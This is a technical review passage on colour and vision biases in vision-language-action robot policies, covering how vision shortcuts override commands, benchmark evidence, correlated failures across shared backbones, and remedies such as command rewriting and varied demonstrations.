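The first policy has a colour gap of 82 percentage points, although it interprets the two commands equally well and its backbone is not biased towards red. If the robot had reached for the red cup in every demonstration, the prior for the grey cup would be zero, so no command could make the policy reach for it.

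### How much the scene gives away

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, show that there is a limit to how much a policy can gain in training from using the command:

lowest loss without the command − lowest loss with it ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the command ℓ that remains once the image v is known. If the image determines the command, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a policy that ignores commands can fit the demonstrations as well as one that follows commands. This applies to any policy trained on such data, whether or not it has a VLM.

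To estimate H, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the command from a single frame of a demonstration. The remaining uncertainty about the command was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for ten LIBERO tasks and 0.072 for their own dataset, which has 75 commands and randomly arranged objects. If they used natural logarithms, 75 equally likely commands would have an uncertainty of about 4.3, so one frame removed more than 98% of the uncertainty even in the more varied dataset.

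These figures probably exaggerate how much the scene reveals at the start of a task, because the frames came from random moments in the demonstrations, and the command is much easier to guess once the gripper is holding an object. The estimates also depend on how confident the classifier was, which is different from how often it was right.

Lian and colleagues tested the shortcut more directly by training a policy based on Qwen3-VL-4B without any commands and comparing it with one trained normally:

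| Benchmark | Success with commands | Success without commands |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO Goal share one scene, and the policy without commands did about as well there as if it had picked a task at random. On the other benchmarks, the scene alone was nearly always enough for the policy to choose the right task.

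The experiment shows that the data make the shortcut possible, but not that a policy trained with commands uses it. The normal policy scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, which shows that it uses the command when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. In another test, the researchers trained a policy without commands on two varied collections of real demonstrations and tested it in SimplerEnv, whose simulated scenes look different. It almost never succeeded, which they present as key evidence for the shortcut. But a comparable policy trained with commands succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so it must have learned more than the shortcut.

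The LangForce method trains a policy with and without access to the command at the same time, and rewards features that reveal more about the command than the image alone does. This raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The training objective, as well as the demonstrations, can therefore affect how strongly a robot relies on the scene.

Collecting more data does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones from different laboratories, and *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to limited variety within each of these sub-datasets and large differences between them. In one of the paper's settings, all the objects in a sub-dataset have the same colour. If one laboratory used only red objects and mostly pushed them, and another used only blue objects and mostly lifted them, a policy trained on both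 datasets could learn to choose the movement by colour.

### Commands that conflict with habit

If a policy has learned a vision shortcut, it should carry on with the familiar task when it gets a different command in a familiar scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF to test this. It has 50 tasks in LIBERO scenes, each with a new but feasible command. Some commands name an object that was only part of the background during training, and others name an object that the fine-tuning data did not include. The researchers recorded whether the robot touched the named object, whether it completed the new task, and whether it completed the old one instead:

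| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots often completed the old task, so they could still control their arms. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with another set of altered LIBERO tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 96% of trials when they reworded the command but in only 1% when they changed the task.

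Fang and colleagues then removed the familiar object from some of the scenes. π0.5's success with the same new commands rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, which suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the robot away from the target. But removing any object makes a scene simpler, and that may explain some of the improvement. Removing an object that was never a target would show how much of the improvement comes from the simpler scene.

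The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real arm. In one scene it had to choose between cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which differ in appearance but not in shape. The fine-tuning data contained 20 demonstrations with the Coke can but only one with each of the others, and the robot sometimes chose the wrong can when told to pick up the Sprite or the Fanta. If the Coke can was the usual red, anyone who saw only these mistakes might conclude that the robot had inherited a preference for red.

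Varying the number of demonstrations gives good evidence that the robot data matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the dominant task and up to two of each of four less familiar tasks. On the less familiar tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 of 40 with one per task and 22 of 40 with two. The starting model was the same each time, so differences in the backbone can't explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from learning the movements rather than from following the command more closely.

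The training procedure can also make the problem worse. In one variant, the researchers used a common technique from image generation, removing the command at random during fine-tuning. On one group of tasks, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the old object from 61.3% to 89.3%.

Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, leaves the original policy's weights unchanged. At each step, the software computes one action with the command and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

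a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, the result is the policy's normal action. For π0.5, the researchers used ω = 1.5, which moves the action 1.5 times as far from what the scene alone suggests. They got the best results when a separate policy, trained without commands, supplied a_without. π0.5 then completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%, and completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. The drop on the old task was much larger than the gain on the new ones, so in many trials the robot presumably completed neither.

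The method also increased how often π0.5 touched named objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data, from 20.7% to 36.4%. VLAs may therefore retain some of the knowledge they appear to lose in robot training, with the shortcut preventing the robot from acting on it.

### Replacing a policy's internal activity

Researchers can also test what determines a policy's actions by changing its internal activity. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the internal activity of five VLAs during one task (A), then inserted it while the robot attempted another (B). π0.5 followed A's movements instead of B's 99.6% of the time and succeeded at B in only 2.6% of trials. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA also followed A's movements more than 96% of the time, but GR00T N1.5 did so only 57.0% of the time and SmolVLA 52.1%.

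The researchers conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, but their experiment on π0.5 does not show that the policy normally ignores where objects are. They replaced the activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which leaves the network little opportunity to respond to the new scene. The result shows that these layers contain the plan for the movement. A test on a real arm supports this reading, because when the researchers moved an object 10 to 15 cm, the unaltered robot went to the object, whereas the robot with inserted activity went to the old position in all 50 trials.

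Their tests with empty commands are more informative about the shortcut:

| Policy and LIBERO tasks | Normal command | Empty command |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| SmolVLA, Object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

Reliance on the scene thus varies greatly between VLAs, even on the same tasks. In an earlier abstract of the study, Grant and colleagues made the stronger claim that "vision completely dominates language" and reported that success with an empty command was statistically indistinguishable from normal. In the later version, which has more than 420,000 trials instead of about 25,000, they limit the claim to four of the five VLAs, and only in scenes that make the task clear.

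A policy may also retain information about the command without acting on it. Simple classifiers could identify the type of command from the VLAs' internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 trials when instructed not to.

Grant and colleagues also tested ACT, the small policy without a VLM that Morgan and colleagues compared with π0.5. These tests can't show whether a VLM is needed for vision to dominate language, because ACT takes no language commands. Inserting activity from another task did not change ACT's actions at all, so that test is uninformative too. ACT failed far more often when the researchers hid part of the workspace from it, but this shows only that it needs to see the workspace.

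A better control is a policy that takes commands but has no VLM. Xu and colleagues tested one, 3D Diffuser, which often failed to pick up the object named in the command. They attribute these failures to visual shortcuts. With familiar objects, 3D Diffuser succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 26% for π0 and 48% for π0.5. This suggests that the problem can arise without a VLM, although 3D Diffuser does use image features from CLIP, which was pretrained on web data.

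### Which words affect the action

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied how different parts of a command affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the commands for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, then restored the original activity in one layer of the action network at a time and measured how much the error in the predicted action changed.

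Both models reacted strongly to an empty command and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", but much less to a command that named an object not in the scene. A policy can therefore use some words while largely ignoring object names, which a robot needs to choose between a red cup and a grey one.

Wulff and Cangelosi partly used a faster approximation of this method. Its results correlated strongly with the exact ones for GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but barely correlated for π0.5 (0.089), so the detailed findings about π0.5's layers are less reliable. They also measured error against the original demonstration and never ran the robot, so a large change in error shows that a word affects the action but not that the model understands it. They consider their results compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, because a command can affect a policy's calculations without changing whether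 the robot succeeds.

Robots do not always rely mainly on vision. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced either the camera images or the robot's body-position readings with zeros and measured how much the action changed. For X-VLA, the images accounted for 29.6% of the combined effect on LIBERO but about 93% on two sets of tasks with a Google robot. Zeros are an unnatural input, so these percentages are rough. Still, if a policy relies mostly on body-position readings, a colour preference in its backbone may have little effect on its movements.

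### Bias from the starting noise

Some biases come from the design of the action generator. π0 and π0.5 build each block of actions from random noise, and Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *ε̃* that this noise affects the direction of the resulting movement. They generated actions from 64 noise samples for 120 combinations of scene and command. Each sample shifted the movement in a similar direction whatever the scene or command, and reversing the sign of the noise tended to reverse the shift.

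The direction of the push depends on the average of the noise over time. For each part of the movement, such as left to right, this average is

ε̄ = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) / H

where H is the number of actions in the block. The noise has an average of zero in the long run, but over 50 actions the average is typically about 0.14 above or below zero, since 1/√50 ≈ 0.14. Successive actions in a smooth movement are closely related, so the generator turns this small average into a shift of the whole movement. Lee and colleagues compared the directions of the average noise and the shift using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. It was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7.

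They corrected the problem by subtracting the average from the noise before generating the actions. They also trained the generator to produce similar actions from a set of noise and its negative. In real-robot tests, this raised π0.5's average success from 40% to 68%.

The noise's push on the arm is not a visual bias, because it doesn't depend on what the robot sees. Its direction changes whenever the software draws new noise, so it averages out over many trials. But it could look like a visual bias in a test that reuses the same noise. If that noise pushed the arm to the left, the robot might do better with objects on the left in every trial. Researchers can rule this out by drawing new noise for each trial. The push is unlikely to cause a difference in performance between colours if the tests use the same positions for every colour, with either the same noise or enough different noise.

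### Separating training from inheritance

For a robot that prefers red objects, the two explanations predict different results in these experiments:

| Experiment | If robot training created the preference | If the robot inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey the most common colour in the demonstrations | The robot prefers grey | The robot still prefers red, though perhaps less strongly |
| Train the preference for red out of the backbone | The preference remains | The preference disappears or weakens |
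| Train a policy that takes commands but has no web pretraining | It also prefers red | It has no preference for red |
| Give an empty command in an unfamiliar scene | The robot has no consistent preference, unless it learned a general link between red and the target | The robot favours red |

Fang and colleagues' results are good evidence that robot training can create a preference between objects. They are less relevant to *RoboView-Bias*, where there is only one block to move, so a robot can ignore the command and still move the right block. There, the stronger alternative to inheritance is that π0's colour bias came from its fine-tuning data, which probably showed only red blocks. Fine-tuning π0 again on grey blocks alone would test this. If it then did best on grey, the fine-tuning data would be the main cause. If it still did best on saturated colours, inheritance would be more likely,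 provided that the grey blocks were equally easy to see.

The two sources can also act together. In the cup example, suppose a better backbone helps the policy learn the commands, so that the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.99 and 0.01. With the same mostly red demonstrations, the robot now picks the grey cup correctly 84% of the time, and the colour gap shrinks from 82 points to 16. Neither backbone preferred any colour, so a smaller gap after replacing the backbone is not enough to show that the robot inherited its bias.

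A robot might also inherit only part of a bias. If vision encoders pick up colour especially reliably, as Qi and colleagues suggested, the backbone would make the robot more likely to rely on colour, and the demonstrations would determine which colour it preferred.

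## Consequences for reliability and ways to reduce bias

A visual bias makes a robot less reliable than its average success rate suggests, whether the bias came from the backbone or from robot training. If it came from the backbone, other robots built on the same VLM may fail on the same objects. The remedy also depends on the source. Rewriting commands greatly reduced MOKA's measured bias, for example, but it would probably do little for a policy that has never handled a grey block.

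### What an average hides

Suppose that a robot succeeds with 90% of bright objects and 60% of grey ones (these numbers are invented). If q is the share of objects that are bright, then

average success = 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

The robot succeeds 84% of the time in a toy shop where 80% of the objects are bright, but 66% of the time in a hardware warehouse where only 20% are bright. A developer who tested it only in the toy shop would overestimate its success rate in the warehouse by 18 percentage points.

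The difference grows in longer tasks. If the attempts are independent, the robot has a 59% chance of packing five bright objects without a failure, but only an 8% chance with five grey ones.

A second attempt may not help much. If a robot has an independent 60% chance of succeeding with any grey object on each attempt, it succeeds within two attempts 84% of the time. But a visual bias can easily make it fail on the same 40% of grey objects every time, because each object looks the same on every attempt. Its success rate then stays at 60% however often it tries.

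Several current benchmarks report results for separate visual factors. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blur, shadow and a shifted camera. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials but averaged 57.4% and 49.7% under disturbance. π0.5 kept about 77% of its normal success rate when the brightness changed, but only 34% under motion blur and 0.5% under the strongest blur.

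In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% overall, including 93.3% under background changes and 56.4% under camera changes. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) reports results for each type of camera change separately. At its third severity level, eight models averaged 77.7% success with a different field of view, 59.6% with a different camera angle and 44.8% with a different camera position.

None of these three benchmarks reports success rates separately for each object colour, so a robot could score well on all of them and still handle grey objects badly.

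Reporting the score for the worst colour would help, but that score can be low by chance when each colour has few runs. *RoboView-Bias* has 45 runs for each of 141 colours. Even if π0 handled every colour equally well, we would expect its worst colour to score about 34%, compared with its average of 54%. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping similar colours or by testing the worst ones again with new trials.

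### Robots that fail together

A warehouse might keep a second robot for the objects that the first one drops. If each robot fails on 10% of objects and the failures are independent, both fail on 1%. If a common backbone makes them fail on exactly the same objects, both fail on 10%, and the second robot is useless as a backup. Between these extremes, the rate depends on the correlation r between the two robots' failures:

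P(both fail) = f² + r · f(1 − f)

Here f is the failure rate of each robot. With f = 0.1 and r = 0.5, both robots fail on 5.5% of objects.

Robots can fail on the same objects without sharing a backbone. Suppose a warehouse has equal numbers of bright and grey objects, and two unrelated robots each succeed with 90% of the bright ones and 60% of the grey ones. Both robots would fail on 8.5% of objects, compared with 6.25% if each had a 75% success rate for both colours. They might have learned the bias from the same public robot dataset, or the grey objects might simply be harder to see. Inheritance makes shared failure a particular concern because developers who collect separate robot data may still start from the same VLM.

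The same risk applies to a VLM that checks a robot's work. If the VLM has trouble detecting the grey objects that the robot leaves behind, it may report that the table is clear.

There is some evidence that VLMs share weaknesses. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the VLM's answer probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Six VLMs tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models. The correlation was 0.51 within model families and 0.37 across them, so choosing a VLM from another family might reduce shared weaknesses only modestly.

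Part of this correlation could come from the method. Zhang used the same software to choose the blurred area for every VLM, so if it picked the wrong area, the blur should have had little effect on any of the models. The correlation also concerns sensitivity to the picture, not wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) directly measures how often models make the same errors, though it mostly covers language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection of results and 42% in another, roughly double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. The pair closest to sharing a backbone, a Llama VLM and the related text-only model, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

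The evidence from robots is less direct. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on unfamiliar commands into four types:

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right object but moved too far or too little | 23% | 22% |
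| Abandoned a later step | 5% | 7% |

The proportions are almost identical, although the two VLAs have different backbones. Both were fine-tuned on the same 40 tasks, which could explain the similarity. One person did all the labelling, and the proportions do not show whether the two robots failed on the same objects.

Some weaknesses that VLAs share have little to do with vision. All seven VLAs in *LIBERO-MOR* lost at least 41% of their normal success when their actions were delayed. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports repeated movements and unstable grasps in every policy it tested on a real arm.

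Researchers could test for shared failures with results like those in *LIBERO-MOR*, where every VLA attempted the same 13,200 disturbed trials. They would count how often each pair of VLAs failed on the same trial, then compare pairs that share a backbone with pairs that don't. Pairs with the same backbone but different robot data would be the most informative.

### Rewriting the command

Liu and colleagues' remedy in *RoboView-Bias*, the Semantic Grounding Layer, acts before the robot moves. First, a VLM lists the objects in the scene with their category, colour, size, position and other attributes. Simple rules then identify objects that could be confused under the command because they share a category, and choose an attribute that separates them. The rules try colour first, then whether the object is solid or hollow, then size and position. Finally, the software writes a more precise command.

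For example, suppose the command is "put the small geometry into the box" and the table has a red cube and a blue pyramid, which both count as "geometry". The new command would specify the red cube.

The layer reduced MOKA's bias coefficient by 54.5%. It suits MOKA because MOKA's detector, GroundedSAM, depends on clear descriptions, whereas SimpleAgent and π0 have no separate detector to benefit from them. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvements in these two agents to the simple test scenes, where the original command was already fairly clear because there was only one block to move.

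The 54.5% figure may overstate how much the layer reduced colour bias. The test varied the wording of the command as well as the block's colour, so some of the improvement may come from lower sensitivity to wording. The coefficient also falls when an agent succeeds more often. With five runs per instance, the coefficient that chance alone produces would fall from 82% to 37%, a reduction of 55%, if success rose from 23% to 60% with no change in colour bias. Success rates for grey and saturated blocks, with and without the layer, would show how much colour bias fell.

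The layer can also introduce errors because it relies on a VLM to describe the scene. Its prompt asks for combined names such as "gray white" when a colour is ambiguous, and VLMs disagree about how to name such colours. A wrong name could make the detector select the wrong object. These mistakes would probably be most common with greys and other weak colours, which the robots already handle worst.

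Tests on VLAs show that adding a colour word to a command can raise or lower success. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) changed one part of a command at a time and measured π0's success in simulation. Success was 42 points higher with "black keyboard" than with "keyboard", but 22 points lower with "yellow plate" than with "plate". Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. In the examples they report for π0.5, adding a colour always lowered success. They searched many pairs of commands for large differences, so chance may explain some of the smaller effects, but not differences as large as 61 points.

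Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Grounder*, trained a VLM to rewrite commands, rewarding it when the robot succeeded. The robots' own weights stayed fixed. One set of tasks required the robot to put an object on a board of a named colour:

| Command on the colour tasks | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten without reward training | 35.9% | 63.5% |
| Rewritten after reward training | 44.8% | 82.8% |

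Rewriting the commands did not improve π0's performance on these tasks, and the untrained rewriter seems to have made it worse. The trained rewriter raised π0's average from 18.3% to 40.0% across all seven types of task, most of which involve signs and symbols. It could replace "sunrise icon" with "white card with yellow sun", but there is less to clarify in a command that already names a colour.

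In a separate check of 6,416 rewritten commands, 1.11% named the wrong object or destination. The checking model was from the same family as the rewriting model, so it may have missed errors they share.

A developer can limit the harm by keeping the original command unless there is good reason to change it. *Think Only When Needed* (2026) describes a system that considers at most two additions to a command and restores the original if neither passes its checks. Watts and Cui instead derived 10 to 20 rewriting rules from commands they had already tested on the robot. On 12 new tasks, these rules raised π0's success by 16% to 27% compared with the original commands. Neither method was designed to reduce colour bias, and both would need testing on grey objects.

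### Varying the demonstrations

If the robot learned the bias from its demonstrations, the most direct remedy is to change the demonstrations. For example, Liu and colleagues could have recorded π0's 350 demonstrations using blocks in ten colours, including several greys, with 35 demonstrations per colour.

The new data could replace one bias with another if colour were correlated with any other feature. Assigning colours at random within each position and shape would prevent this.

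In a simulator, much of this variety is easy to produce. A block's colour doesn't affect how the arm should move, so developers can record one movement and render it with blocks of different colours. They can also film it from several cameras at once. Liu and colleagues recorded each demonstration from four cameras but gave π0 the pictures from only two of them. On a real robot, extra cameras are still fairly easy to add, but new colours require new objects or edited pictures.

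Developers do not need a demonstration for every combination of colour and camera position. Ten colours and 21 camera positions make 210 combinations, so 350 demonstrations would provide fewer than two of each. Varying the two factors independently may be enough if the policy can combine what it learns about each. Testing the policy on held-out combinations would show whether it can.

The classifier experiments and Fang and colleagues' tests on π0.5 suggest that a modest number of grey objects could be enough, as long as they appear in the same tasks as the bright ones. This remedy could work even against an inherited bias, but it can't help MOKA, which doesn't learn from demonstrations.

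### Correcting the backbone

Developers could instead correct the VLM before robot training. They would train it on pointing tasks with balanced colours, then check that its colour gap had shrunk and its other abilities had not declined. Every robot built on the corrected VLM could benefit, including robots whose developers had never tested for colour bias.

The correction might not last, because robot training on mostly red objects could create the same bias again. The extra training might also make the VLM a worse starting point, as it did for some of Lin and colleagues' VLMs. Anyone who uses a finished VLA such as π0.5 would have to correct the original VLM and then repeat the robot pretraining, which is expensive.

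Correcting an agent like MOKA is much simpler, because the developers can replace the VLM with a corrected version and test the agent immediately.

### Is the backbone worth preserving?

The argument for preserving the backbone is that its knowledge helps robots handle unfamiliar scenes. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave the robot two copies of the vision encoder, one frozen and one trainable, wrote its actions as ordinary strings of digits, and kept image-and-text data in the training mixture. With all three changes, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 52.4% to 76.6% and π0's from 53.2% to 59.9% in simulated scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting, textures and camera positions.

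The frozen encoder accounted for only a small part of OpenVLA's improvement, since the other two methods alone raised success to 73.1%. The improvement was also larger in scenes that resembled the training data (35.0% to 78.5%), so much of it was better general performance rather than resistance to visual changes. π0's average rose, but its success on one of the four tasks, picking up a can, fell from 77.0% to 60.3%. The cause may be the switch to digits, which replaced π0's usual way of generating actions.

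The drawback of preserving the backbone is that its biases can still affect the robot. The frozen encoder in this design supplies the VLM's original features throughout robot training, so any colour preference in them remains in the robot's input. The rest of the network can learn to compensate, but only if the demonstrations conflict with that preference.

Reducing the colour gap is not always worth a loss of skill. In a hypothetical example, preserving the backbone raises success from 75% to 85% on bright objects and from 55% to 60% on grey ones. The gap grows from 20 to 25 points, but the robot handles both kinds of object better. For reliability, the success rate on the objects the robot handles worst matters more than the gap. Developers therefore have good reason to preserve the backbone and use varied demonstrations to correct the bias, as long as they check the results for grey objects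 separately.

### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source of the bias | Remedy most likely to work | Remedy least likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear descriptions passed to a detector, as in MOKA | Rewrite the command, or use the same colour terms in both models | Vary the demonstrations |
| The VLM in a VLM-driven agent | Correct or replace the VLM | Vary the demonstrations |
| Narrow robot demonstrations | Vary colours and viewpoints in the demonstrations | Replace the backbone |
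| The backbone of a VLA | Correct the backbone, or use demonstrations that contradict the bias | Rewrite the command |
| Poor contrast in the scene | Improve the lighting or the camera | Replace the backbone |

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues tested on LIBERO-CF, is another option when a policy follows a vision shortcut instead of the command. It strengthens the effect of the command, so it would not help a robot that has chosen the correct grey block but can't grasp it.

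Kwon and colleagues show that whether a correction works depends on the type of failure. After they moved the base of a real robot arm, π0.5 kept missing its grasps in the same way. A person watched a failure and wrote a one-sentence correction, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which software converted into a small adjustment to the arm's movement. In each of two tests with a familiar object, success rose from 10 of 30 trials to 30 of 30. The method did not improve shirt folding or box stacking, which require a plan with several steps.

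Even a suitable correction can do harm if the robot always applies it. On a simulated microwave task, always applying a correction fixed 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures. When GPT-5 mini wrote the corrections instead of a person, they fixed no failures in up to ten attempts. A newer VLM might write better ones, but automatic corrections need to be tested on the robot itself.

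A bias with several sources may need several remedies. In the earlier hypothetical laboratory example, balancing the demonstrations and switching backbones would each remove part of the 30-point colour gap, but removing the last 4 points might require better lighting rather than more training.
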